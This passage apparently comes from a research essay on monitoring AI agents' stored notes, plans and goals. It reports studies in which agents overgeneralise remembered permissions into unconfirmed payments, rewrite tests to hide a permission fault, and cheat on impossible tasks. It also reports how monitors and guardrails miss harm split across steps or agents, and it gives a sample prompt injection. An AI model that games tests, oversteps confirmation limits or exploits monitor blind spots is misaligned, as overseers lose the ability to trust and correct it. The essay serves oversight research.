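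A monitor with both the note and the original conversation could compare them to spot write-time overgeneralisation, but this would not reveal read-time overgeneralisation, because the note is accurate and the error depends on how the model uses it.

### Correct repairs that became cheating

In another experiment, the agents learned a habit instead of a permission. In programming, a test is a short piece of code that checks whether other code gives the right result. In each of ten sessions, the code had been changed on purpose and the test was out of date, so the agent was right to update the test. The agent couldn't edit the code, and it kept a running note of what it had learned.

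Liang and colleagues then reversed the situation in 50 cases, so that the test was correct and the code was a faulty safeguard. The agent should have left the failing test alone and reported the fault. In one case, a faulty permission check gave anyone with an unknown role the rights of an administrator. Across five Claude models, agents with notes altered the test to hide this fault in 33 of 60 runs, while agents without memory did so in none of 15. In 30 of those 33 runs, the new test required that an unknown role be able to delete things, so it would fail if a programmer later repaired the permission check.

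The next table gives the percentages for the five models. The percentages for unsafe actions cover the everyday tasks in which the agent should have asked the user, and those for hidden faults cover all 50 safeguards.

| Model | Unsafe actions: no memory | Raw log | Note | Hidden faults: no memory | Raw log | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4 | 33.7 | 79.0 | 11.0 | 44.7 | 78.0 |
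| Opus 4.7 | 0.6 | 22.6 | 57.6 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 76.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 10.9 | 13.7 | 39.1 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 82.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 41.2 |
| Fable 5 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 |

Each figure for hidden faults with notes comes from only six notes per model, which the researchers tested many times. This small sample may explain why Opus 4.8 hid 41.2 percent of the faults after ten repair sessions but only 17.8 percent after fifteen. Fable 5's zero with raw logs is also limited evidence, because its safety classifier ended 90.7 percent of those runs with a refusal.

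The researchers also used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The instructions tell the agent not to modify the tests and to stop if they are inconsistent. With notes from the ten repair sessions, Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29 to 74 percent. The rate rose by 19 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 4 for Sonnet 4.6, so within each family the newer model's cheating rate rose more.

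In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether its note applied before acting on it. It first observed that the task had nothing to do with the small repositories in its notes, and it left the tests alone. After its submission failed, it decided that the task did match its usual pattern and edited the test. In another run, Sonnet 5 went further and dismissed the instruction not to modify tests as boilerplate.

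Among runs that finished, Fable 5, the strongest of these models, cheated in 22 percent without notes and 34 percent with them. Liang and colleagues counted runs that reached a limit of 300 messages as honest, so its rates across all runs were 18 and 19 percent. Together these figures imply that Fable 5 finished roughly four-fifths of its runs without notes and a little over half with them. The notes may therefore have made it more willing to cheat but less likely to finish. Opus 4.8 was affected much more, with its rate among finished runs rising from 60 to 95 percent.

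### An audit of 599 notes

Liang and colleagues checked whether the wording of the notes predicted the harm. They had a language model rate each permission note and the instruction behind it on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion (level 0) to general permission that includes irreversible actions affecting others (level 4). Of 599 notes from the five Claude models, 93.0 percent were broader than the instruction, and the average difference across all 599 was 2.05 levels. The median instruction was at level 1 and the median note at level 3. Two other models repeated the ratings, and each was within one level of the first model on at least 94 percent of the notes.

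These ratings reveal a fault in how the agents write, but they are of little use for finding dangerous notes, because an audit that flags 93 percent of notes barely narrows the search. The finer ratings didn't help much either. Notes at level 2 or below still led to unsafe actions in 79.1 percent of runs, compared with 86.0 percent for notes at level 4. Liang and colleagues conclude that an audit has to test what the agent does as well as read its notes.

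The comparison between models supports this. Every model's notes were broader than the original instructions, by an average of at least 1.63 levels. Yet Fable 5 acted unsafely in about 5 percent of runs, while Sonnet 4.6 did so in about 80 percent. Much of the difference probably comes from how each model treats a broad permission, which depends on its weights. But each model used its own notes, so differences in wording could also have contributed. Giving Fable 5's notes to Sonnet 4.6 would help separate the two causes.

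OpenAI's GPT-5.6 stated a standing rule in only 15 percent of its permission notes, compared with 69 to 94 percent for the Claude models. Its notes still raised the rate of unsafe actions in every group of tasks.

Wording did make a difference in one case. Liang and colleagues filled the memory file with a harmless user profile, on subjects such as gardening, before the chore. With the longest profile, Sonnet 4.6 wrote fewer notes that stated a standing rule, and its average rate of unsafe actions fell from 80.1 to 52.8 percent. The notes that did state a standing rule were about as harmful as before, so the improvement must have come from the other notes. A monitor that looked for standing rules would have provided some information about Sonnet 4.6, but the other Claude models in this test showed no comparable, consistent reduction.

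### Why the two studies differ

Both studies tested Sonnet 4.6, so the age of the models alone doesn't explain why the results conflict. Altering Sonnet 4.6's notes had little effect on its answers to HotpotQA questions, but a note about confirmation changed what it did in most high-stakes tasks.

Much of the explanation is that the researchers measured different things. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* mostly reports how many tasks an agent completes. A note raises that figure only if it helps the agent do something it would otherwise have got wrong. Liang and colleagues measured whether the agent skipped a check. Sonnet 4.6 can send a payment with or without a note, so the note only has to make it more likely to do so without asking. An agent that skips a check still succeeds at an ordinary task where nothing is wrong, so a success rate wouldn't show the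 change.

The notes also differed in how much they added to what the model already knew. A capable model would probably refine a search that returns unrelated results without being advised to, but it can't know from its training that this user dislikes confirmation questions or that the code in this repository is read-only. The weak effect of general advice follows from two of the three explanations above, vagueness and prior knowledge, and neither applies to a specific statement about the user or the files.

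The content of an agent's stored notes, and not just their presence, appears to affect its judgments. Liang and colleagues mostly compared notes with no notes, which leaves open the possibility that any block of stored text makes an agent careless. In another of their experiments, agents reviewed users' work with notes that recorded either a request for kindness after a painful event or a complaint that uncritical feedback had let mistakes through. With the notes about kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one 55 percent of the time, up from 21 percent. With the notes about rigour, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60.5 percent of sound arguments, up from about 1 percent. Meaningless filler would be very unlikely to push judgments in opposite directions.

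Raw logs helped agents more than condensed notes did in the household tasks, and they usually did less harm in *The Memory Trap*. Both results make sense if a raw log preserves the details of the original episode. A log of a similar chore shows which steps worked and in what order. If a user waived confirmation for deleting a to-do file, the log shows that the waiver was for a to-do file, which can make the model less likely to extend it to payments. A condensed note tends to lose both kinds of detail.

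Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* that experience from harmless tasks alone can make agents less safe in high-risk situations. They attribute this to the experience's focus on getting things done. Yanyan Zhao, the contact author of the study with the filler notes, is also an author of this paper. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) list memory as one of four routes by which self-improving agents can drift towards harmful behaviour.

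Liang and colleagues designed their later tasks to fall outside the scope of the notes, so their percentages don't show how often the problem would occur in ordinary use. Their agents also received one short memory file automatically, whereas a deployed agent may have hundreds of notes and retrieve only a few.

### Mistakes a monitor of the notes would make

In the study with the filler notes, the stored text was unfaithful, and a monitor would credit it with too much influence. The monitor might read the advice about looking up exact names and predict more mistakes without it, when the results would have been about the same. If safety advice works the same way, a note such as "Check that a payee is genuine" might reassure a monitor without restraining the agent. The researchers didn't test notes of that kind.

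A monitor of the notes in *The Memory Trap* would make a different mistake. The note about confirmation is faithful in that it causes the unsafe payment, but its text is incomplete. It doesn't mention payments or any wish to cause harm, and how broadly the agent applies it depends on the model. A monitor looking for harmful goals would probably approve the note. A monitor that flagged every overly broad permission would flag nearly all the notes, including those of Fable 5, which seldom acted on them unsafely.

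Even if a monitor read the rest of the agent's input, it couldn't tell from the text alone whether the agent would act on a stored note. In the high-stakes tasks, a standing instruction told every agent to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted. The monitor would therefore see both this caution and the note's permission, but Sonnet 4.6 usually acted on the permission and Fable 5 on the caution.

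A monitor would also need the original conversation to judge whether a permission was too broad. Once a program such as Claude Code has deleted the transcript, an audit could find "Don't ask before cancelling things" with no record that the budget agent's family was talking about a film subscription. Liang and colleagues suggest storing each note with its scope, including the task, the occasion and the person who gave permission, and having the program ask the user before it relies on a remembered preference to do something irreversible. Asking would protect the family even if the note was badly worded.

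A developer can also test a note by running the agent on simulated high-stakes tasks with and without it. Ten runs of each kind were enough for the payment note, because the agent acted unsafely in every run with the note and in none without it. Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. A developer would need several hundred runs of each kind to distinguish Fable 5's rate of 4.8 percent with memory from its rate of 1.3 percent without it, and would still learn only about the simulated situations.

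## Whether agents follow the plans they write

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose grading each plan before an agent acts, which assumes that the agent will then follow it. Suppose the budget agent notes that the family's gas contract costs too much, decides to switch supplier, and writes five steps for doing so. Its decision might not follow from its reasons, its next action might not match its decision, or it might depart from the five steps over the whole run. Researchers have measured each of these mismatches, with very different results.

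### From a decision to the next action

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em poker against copies of themselves. Poker suits this test because a program can work out a reasonable action for every decision. It compares the player's equity, which is the chance of winning the pot, with the pot odds, which are the share of the final pot that the player must pay to stay in:

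pot odds = cost of calling / (pot + cost of calling)

If the pot holds 50 chips and calling costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or about 0.167, so calling is profitable on average for a player who wins more than one time in six. Wang's rule is to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. This rule simplifies good poker, but it provides a fixed reference for every decision.

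Some players had to state their decision on a labelled line before giving the action in a format the program could execute. The action differed from the stated decision in 0.7 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 percent for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. DeepSeek's figure covers only the 62 percent of its replies that contained the label.

Wang also tried a cruder method, which searched the model's free text for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match as the decision. By this method, Haiku appeared to contradict itself in 26.4 percent of cases and Flash-Lite in 22.0 percent, but most of these contradictions were errors of the method. If a player writes "I should raise, though against one more opponent it would be best to call", the method records the decision as a call when the player chose to raise. A monitor that guesses an agent's decision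 from free text could make the same mistake, and a developer can avoid it by requiring the agent to state its decision on a labelled line.

The model stated its decision and acted in the same reply, with no new information in between. A stored plan has to guide the agent's actions across later calls and after unexpected results, so these low rates apply only to the shortest possible plan, a single action that the model takes immediately.

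### From reasons to a decision

In a separate run, Haiku wrote four lines for each decision: its estimate of its equity, the pot odds, the rule, and its decision. In one case it put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule it had just copied out required a raise whenever equity was above 0.217, but Haiku decided to call because it considered its hand only marginal against several opponents. A monitor that had read only the first three lines would have wrongly predicted a raise.

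Haiku's choice differed from the reference action in 731 of 1,928 decisions, and Wang could classify 653 of these. Haiku had misjudged its equity by more than 0.15 in 37.8 percent of the classified decisions, and another 28.8 percent were close calls. In the remaining 218 (33.4 percent), Haiku's estimates were reasonable but its decision broke the rule, and it was too cautious in all but one.

Wang then told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, even with a weak-looking hand. The share of decisions that broke the rule fell from 13.9 to 6.8 percent, and nearly all the errors were still cautious. In the original runs, DeepSeek-Reasoner broke its own rule in 3.1 percent of decisions, compared with 11.3 percent for Haiku.

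This caution is an unwritten tendency, like the early queen moves of Dennett's chess program. Haiku's text contains remarks about weak hands but no statement that caution overrides the rule. A reader would notice the tendency only by comparing many decisions with the rule and seeing that the errors ran in one direction.

Putting the rule in the standing instructions didn't reliably help. Flash-Lite's choice matched the reference action 49.3 percent of the time when its instructions contained a version of the rule, and 55.9 percent when they didn't. Finding a sound rule in an agent's instruction file therefore doesn't establish that the agent's decisions follow from it.

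### From a long plan to the whole run

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested whether agents follow plans with several steps. The model wrote a plan, and the program then gave it that plan while it worked through the task one action at a time. Nothing forced it to follow the steps. A checking program looked for each step in the record of the run. It counted a plan as preserved if every step it could check appeared in the planned order, even with other actions in between. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the plan was preserved.

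| Task | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Website tasks (Mind2Web) | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| Website tasks (WebArena) | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |

The models preserved longer plans less often. In the household tasks, they preserved between 36 and 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, between 5 and 21 percent of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some of this decline is expected because a single missing step counts as a failure. If an agent carries out each step with probability p, independently of the others, it preserves a plan of n steps with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.8, that gives about 37 percent for plans of four or five steps and 23 percent for six or seven. DeepSeek's rates were 36.7 and 21.4 percent, so its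 reliability per step may have been about the same for both groups. The other two models' rates fell faster than DeepSeek's.

The percentages are also less certain than they look. Two people judged whether each of 100 household runs followed its plan, and Oota and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.31 between the checking program and one person, and 0.34 between the program and the other. It was only 0.35 between the two people, so people evidently find this hard to judge.

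Leaving a plan can be sensible, which makes it harder to judge how well an agent follows its plans. If an agent plans to search three cupboards for a mug and finds it in the first, it should skip the other two. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives instructions for a language model that grades how well agents keep to their plans. If the agent had to replan, the grader checks whether it followed the revised plan. The lowest marks go to agents that largely ignored the original plan or didn't follow the revised one.

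Agents make some use of plans. *From Plan to Action* (2026) analyses 21,120 runs of a programming agent with four models. A standard plan improved the results, and periodic reminders of the plan reduced violations. A poor plan led to worse results than no plan, so the agents can hardly have ignored it. Without a plan, the agents fell back on working habits from training, which are not written in any file, and applied them inconsistently.

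A developer can make a plan more binding by having the surrounding program hand out the steps. Oota and colleagues tried several such designs, including one in which the program splits the task into subgoals and gives each to a separate worker. DeepSeek's success rate in the household tasks rose from 48.0 percent with an unenforced plan to 84.0 percent with this design. The program guarantees the order of the steps but not their completion. DeepSeek completed every step in only 37.1 percent of these tasks before reaching the limit on its actions. The model also still chooses its own actions within each step, so a monitor that has approved the step "compare savings accounts" would still have to watch what the worker does.

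### Failures with a good plan

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave agents plans based on human experts' annotations, so that bad planning would not explain the agents' failures. The plans averaged three subgoals and covered tasks on live websites, such as finding a shop's opening hours. OpenAI's small model gpt-5-nano completed all the subgoals in 38.5 percent of the plans and succeeded at 36.4 percent of the tasks, as judged by a language model. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3 percent. Current leading models would probably do better.

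gpt-5-nano's errors were mostly clumsy. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of its direct jumps to a web address led to pages that didn't exist. In 10.4 percent of the failures, it repeated the same action more than three times. It took 16.7 percent of its actions outside the website it was supposed to use, often because it got stuck and resorted to a general web search. A monitor that compared these actions with the plan would detect that the agent had left its assigned site without explanation, which an agent with a hidden aim might also do.

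*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of models playing puzzle games, in which a planner sets subgoals and an actor chooses the moves. The actor can depart from the plan because the two models understand the current position differently, which is easy to mistake for disobedience. The researchers had each model fill in a short form about the position, such as how many doors were locked, without seeing the other's answers. They called any difference between the two forms a mismatch.

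In one puzzle, the actor misjudged a box as being one column further right than it was, so it moved right twice instead of right and then up, which made the puzzle unsolvable. The planner's subgoal was sound and the actor was trying to achieve it, but the two were using different positions for the box.

At least one mismatch occurred in 85.0 percent of failed runs. The actor failed to pursue its subgoal in 31.1 percent, and 8.4 percent showed limited ability in planning or execution. These categories overlap. A mismatch also occurred in 82.9 percent of the runs in which the actor pursued every subgoal.

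A run of any length counts toward the 85 percent figure if it contains a single mismatch, so the figure doesn't show that mismatches caused the failures. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played both roles from screenshots, the forms differed at 41.6 percent of handovers. If handovers were independent, a run with only four would have an 88 percent chance of containing a mismatch (1 − 0.584⁴).

Experiments that changed what the actor knew are better evidence of cause. When Sol received an impossible subgoal, it correctly handed control back to the planner in only 0.4 percent of cases. When the researchers added the relevant facts about the position, it did so in 94.5 percent. When they added random statements in the same format instead, the rate was 0.1 percent. In another test, they gave the true position to Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, working as a pair, and the pair's success rate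 rose from 47.2 to 84.1 percent.

Li and colleagues treat the forms as indirect evidence of how each model interprets the position, and don't assume that the forms reveal what the model believes. The same caution applies to an agent's stored observations.

### When an agent acts against its own report

An agent can also have the right information and not use it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, in a small maze where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It saw the whole map at every step. In three cases the researchers examined closely, the model walked into a wall. When they asked it about the same position, it correctly said each time that the direction was blocked. Three cases are only an illustration, and because the question came in a separate call, it may have drawn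 out information the model hadn't used when it chose its move.

The researchers therefore also estimated the model's beliefs from inside the network. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read facts such as the agent's location from the model's activations. They also worked out from the model's choices how much it seemed to value reaching each position. From these they calculated a belief-action gap for each move:

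gap = max_b E[g(b)] − E[g(a)]

Here a is the move the model chose, and b ranges over all four possible moves. The function g gives the inferred value of the position a move leads to, and E is the average over the positions the model might believe it is in, based on the probes. If the best move has an average value of 2.0 and the model chooses one with an average value of 1.5, the gap is 0.5.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. But the probes identified its exact location less often after reasoning (13.1 percent of the time) than before (34.8 percent). So reasoning seems to have made the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. These numbers are rough, because the inferred values predicted only 45.2 percent of the moves it made after reasoning, compared with the 25 percent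 expected from guessing among four moves.

The gap measures inconsistency, so an agent with harmful values can still have a small gap. The method would infer from the budget agent's choices that the agent values its favoured bank, and the gap would be close to zero every month. To find the harmful preference, someone would have to compare the inferred values with the family's stated goal.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. Its choice typically settled about halfway through. The model clearly stated its choice in the text in 753 decisions, and in all but one of these the choice had settled before the statement, by a median of 523 tokens. A monitor reading the reasoning would therefore usually learn of the choice after it had settled, but before the model moved.

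The reasoning text nevertheless influenced the choice. The researchers added a sentence to it stating that the model's second-choice move was correct. When the model had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70 percent, it switched to the suggested move every time. When that probability was at least 95 percent, it still switched in 62.5 percent of cases. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6 percent of cases. Pushing the model's activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases, no more often than pushing them in a random direction. In this maze, editing the written reasoning controlled the model's moves much better than the internal edits the researchers tried.

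### Telling a mistake from a hidden aim

None of these researchers gave an agent a secret goal. Their results show how ordinary agents fail, and a monitor would have to distinguish concealment from these failures. Suppose an agent conceals a harmful aim in 10 of 1,000 runs and departs from its plan in all 10. If it also departs from its plan in three-quarters of the honest runs, roughly the rate in the household tasks, a monitor that flagged every departure would flag about 740 honest runs along with the 10 harmful ones.

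A more useful test changes what the agent knows. Suppose the budget agent plans to move the surplus into the account that pays 3 percent, but the money ends up at its favoured bank, which pays 2 percent. The agent may have misread the list of accounts. An investigator could reorder the banks and rerun the decision with the interest rates stated plainly, as Li and colleagues did with the positions in their games. If the error disappears, the agent probably misread the list. If the money still goes to the same bank wherever that bank appears in the list, misreading is a poor explanation.

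Errors that all run in one direction also deserve attention, though they don't prove that an agent is hiding anything. Haiku's poker errors were almost all in one direction, yet it gave its reasons openly, and the errors halved when Wang told it to stop hedging. For an agent that handles money, who gains from the errors is more informative than their direction. A cautious agent would leave money in the current account for all kinds of reasons, whereas a biased one would keep paying the same bank. An agent trying to conceal its aim could mix in some harmless errors, but it would still have to make enough errors that serve the aim to achieve it.

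### Which plans predict what comes next

A labelled decision about the next action is the best evidence of what an agent will do, and a developer can have the program wait for a monitor's approval before the action. A short plan that the agent has revised since its last result is probably the next best. When Oota and colleagues let agents revise the rest of a household plan after each step, the agents completed every step of their plans, which averaged about four steps. Agents that had to keep to a fixed plan of about six steps completed every step in only 54 to 73 percent of tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the revised plans were shorter and the agents that could revise them could drop steps they no longer expected to complete.

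A long plan written at the start is weak evidence of the order in which an agent will act, and a polished plan is little better. When a language model graded the plans for the household tasks, its grades had almost no relation to whether the agent succeeded, with correlations of at most 0.18. General rules and personas predict particular actions even less well.

Agents seldom follow long plans exactly, but a monitor still shouldn't disregard a harmful plan, because most harm doesn't require the whole sequence. If step two of six is "send the customer list to the outside address", the agent can do the damage and then abandon the other steps. So it makes sense for a monitor to judge each step by the harm it would do alone, and to check again when the agent is about to take it. The second check can't replace the first, because a monitor that reads only "Transfer 180 euros to account 4471" may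 need the earlier plan to tell what the money is for.

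## How well language models recognise harm in goals and plans

Even if an agent follows its stored goals and plans exactly, a monitor still has to recognise which of them are harmful. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini largely assumed that a system weaker than the agent could do this. Tests since 2023 suggest that language models usually recognise harm when the text describes the harmful act, but often miss it when the text describes only the preparations.

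### An early monitor for AutoGPT

*Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild* (Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor for AutoGPT, the early agent that Colognese had in mind. The monitor ran on a version of gpt-3.5-turbo. Whenever AutoGPT was about to use the internet or the file system, the monitor read the task, the agent's stated thoughts and the proposed action, and gave a safety score from 0 to 100. The program stopped the agent if the score was too low.

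The researchers started with 1,965 real AutoGPT outputs. They inspected 100, found one that had strayed from its task and none that was unsafe, and treated the whole set as harmless. They then wrote 57 bad outputs by hand, 30 of them dangerous and 27 off-task, and replaced 30 percent of the real outputs with copies of these. The monitor flagged 98.3 percent of the bad outputs, and 82.1 percent of its alarms were correct. With bad outputs making up 30 percent of the set, this implies a false-positive rate of about 9 percent.

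The recall probably overstates how well the monitor detects harm. Thirty percent of 1,965 is about 590, so each handwritten output appeared about ten times on average, and many must have appeared in both the tuning data and the test data. People who set out to write a dangerous output also tend to make the danger obvious.

### Predicting harm from the early steps

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) is a harder test because the monitor sees only the steps in a run before the first openly unethical one, and has to predict whether such a step will follow. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 1,000 paired runs of 5 to 10 steps. Both runs in a pair have the same task, but one serves a hidden unethical objective. In one example, someone who handles PhD admissions publishes the criteria, revises the weights in the scoring rubric and discusses how well applicants fit with the faculty. Each step is normal,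 but together they are preparation for pre-selecting candidates with ties to particular professors. The researchers replaced phrases that gave away the hidden objective, such as "presented as".

They scored monitors with F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Half of the runs are unethical, so a monitor that flags every run has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.667. GPT-4o scored lower, at 0.613, and three versions of Qwen3Guard, a model built to detect harmful content, scored between 0.175 and 0.261. GPT-5.4, the most advanced model the researchers could use, scored 0.815. Gemma3-27B, a much smaller open model from Google, scored 0.839, and people scored 0.907.

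The human figure is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers dropped annotators whose F1 was below 0.3, and those who remained agreed with each other only moderately. In other runs that included the openly unethical act, people scored between 0.76 and 0.86, depending on the subject, while GPT-4o and Gemma3-27B scored at least 0.95. Oddly, people did worse with this extra information, but the models' results are clear enough. The models recognised an unethical act almost every time they saw one, and had much more trouble predicting one.

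F1 also doesn't show whether a monitor tends to miss unethical runs or flag harmless ones. The next table gives each model's recall, and the precision it would have if 8 percent of runs were unethical. The researchers took the 8 percent from estimates of the share of user requests that are malicious, and acknowledge that this is only a stand-in for how often agents misbehave.

| Model | Recall (%) | Precision if 8% of runs are unethical (%) |
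|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 86.1 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, without reasoning | 73.2 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | 47.7 | 87.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 37.9 | 89.6 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemma3-27B have similar F1 scores but would be useful for different purposes. GPT-5.4 never flagged an ethical run but missed three in ten unethical runs. Gemma3-27B missed about half as many, but at this rate of misbehaviour about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. No model met the researchers' lenient standard of at least 75 percent recall and at least 70 percent precision.

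Early warning was even harder. When Gemma3-27B was given only the first 40 percent of the permitted steps, its scores fell to between 0.17 and 0.34, depending on the subject. Most other models' scores also fell.

Letting a model reason before it answered usually made it a worse monitor. The F1 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, fell from 0.796 to 0.588. GPT-5-mini sorted the reasoning behind the Qwen3 models' misses by type of fault. Most often, the models treated steps as safe because they followed an official procedure, or judged each step separately without considering their combined effect. Less often, a model concluded that the purpose was innocent. In one such case, someone moves a dependent relative's money through an intermediary account and gives the family summaries that omit individual transactions. The model recognised that the account could enable misuse, but interpreted the phrase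 "reduce scrutiny" as being about privacy. A monitor that reasons this way would probably approve a budget agent that was hiding the fact that 5,000 euros were missing.

All of these runs are synthetic, and one model wrote nearly all of them. Agents that misbehave of their own accord may leave more obvious clues, or fewer clues.

### Guardrails that check a plan before the agent acts

A guardrail is a program, often itself a language model, that checks what an agent is about to do and can block it. Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* that the safest time to step in is often the planning stage, because some actions have severe consequences once carried out. Few examples of harmful plans exist to train a guardrail on, so the researchers built a generator that produces harmless runs, inserts a risk of a known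 type and difficulty, and filters the results. Their guardrail consistently did better than strong alternatives on their own test set, but real harmful plans may not resemble the synthetic ones.

Blocking a whole plan when only part of it is harmful also stops useful work. Suppose the budget agent is comparing electricity tariffs and a web page contains the planted instruction "email the customer's bank statements to this address", an attack called prompt injection. If the agent adds the instruction to its plan, a guardrail that can only allow or block whole plans can't stop the email without stopping the tariff comparison too. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a guardrail that can also return the plan to the agent with feedback so that the agent can remove the harmful part. Under prompt injection, this let agents complete more of the legitimate tasks.

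A guardrail also has to distinguish dangerous text from a dangerous decision by the agent. *StepGuard* (2026) treats these as separate judgments, because an agent that meets a planted instruction and handles it correctly has done nothing unsafe. For example, an agent's store might contain the note "Ignored an email asking for the bank statements". A monitor that flagged alarming words would penalise the agent for recording an attack it had resisted.

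*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports recall and false-positive rates for seven guardrails, including the paper's own. These guardrails check each proposed action against the run so far, so they resemble a monitor that rereads an agent's records before every step. Of the four test sets, SafetyDrift contains runs in which risk builds up gradually, while the other three mostly contain immediate dangers, such as prompt injection and stolen credentials. Each cell gives recall, then the false-positive rate, in percent.

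| Guardrail | SafetyDrift | AgentDojo | ASB | ASSE-Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-4-12B | 40.7 / 77.8 | 67.4 / 6.3 | 16.3 / 0.0 | 42.7 / 1.2 |
| PolicyGuard | 22.2 / 66.7 | 36.8 / 24.7 | 54.4 / 1.9 | 85.1 / 32.5 |
| GuardAgent | 88.9 / 66.7 | 57.8 / 30.6 | 45.7 / 3.5 | 44.3 / 22.2 |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 55.6 / 59.3 | 76.6 / 19.6 | 25.3 / 1.9 | 37.0 / 0.9 |
| SafePred | 37.0 / 44.4 | 33.5 / 5.1 | 37.5 / 1.2 | 14.7 / 30.8 |
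| TRACES | 96.3 / 33.3 | 35.0 / 20.0 | 16.2 / 21.8 | 72.8 / 36.1 |
| DreamGuard | 96.3 / 3.7 | 76.9 / 29.4 | 74.2 / 13.6 | 77.2 / 9.8 |

On SafetyDrift, four of the seven flagged safe runs more often than unsafe ones. DreamGuard did very well there, but Lin and colleagues had trained it on other runs from the same set, and its false-positive rate was much higher on AgentDojo. The SafetyDrift percentages are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the test had only 27 safe and 27 unsafe runs, and that DreamGuard's 3.7 percent false-positive rate would be a single false alarm.

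Whenever a guardrail's false-positive rate was below 2 percent, its recall was at most 54.4 percent. Keeping false positives low is difficult partly because one alarm at any step counts as flagging the whole run. If a guardrail wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 39 percent of harmless 50-step runs (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). False alarms would accumulate in the same way for a monitor that checked an agent's stored goals and plans after every change.

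In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues found similar variation among 22 general language models. On 3,010 examples of answers, code and reasoning, which paired misbehaviour with harmless versions, the rates of misses and false alarms differed substantially from model to model. One model's success as a monitor is therefore weak evidence of how well another would do.

### Harm that the text does not show

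An agent can pursue a harmless goal by harmful means. The family's target of 3,000 euros a month is harmless, but the budget agent could meet it by falsely telling the electricity company that someone in the house is seriously ill, to get a cheaper rate. A monitor that reads only the goal file would miss this. A monitor that reads the plan could catch the lie if the plan includes it. But if the plan is only "get the electricity bill below 100 euros", the agent hasn't yet chosen between switching supplier and lying, so no monitor could tell from the plan which it will do. A developer can reduce this problem by requiring more detailed plans, though agents follow long plans less closely.

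Other harm is visible only across several steps. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to the folder. Each step is an ordinary office task, but in that order they leak the file.

*Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* measures how well monitors recognise harm that is spread across several steps. The researchers took 50 agent tasks in categories such as fraud and harassment, and split the harmful ones into subtasks that looked harmless. Splitting the tasks cut GPT-4o's refusal rate from 50 to 10 percent. Other language models, acting as monitors, then judged from the subtasks whether the user's intention was malicious, with up to 86 percent accuracy. They were considerably more accurate when they saw the original harmful instruction.

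Accuracy dropped drastically when the researchers mixed in unrelated harmless subtasks. This is a problem for monitoring an agent's stored goals and plans, because the few entries that matter are surrounded by months of routine errands. More capable models weren't reliably better monitors, and neither simple prompt changes nor combining several monitors reliably helped. Averaging the ratings of several instances, as Herd proposed, may therefore do little against this kind of harm.

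The steps can also be spread across agents. If one agent finds the file, another moves it and a third creates the link, each store contains only one routine entry. A monitor has to read all three together to notice the leak. Comparing every pair among 1,000,000 stores would take about 500 billion comparisons and would still miss a plan divided among three agents. A practical monitor would have to start from records of which agents exchange messages or share files.

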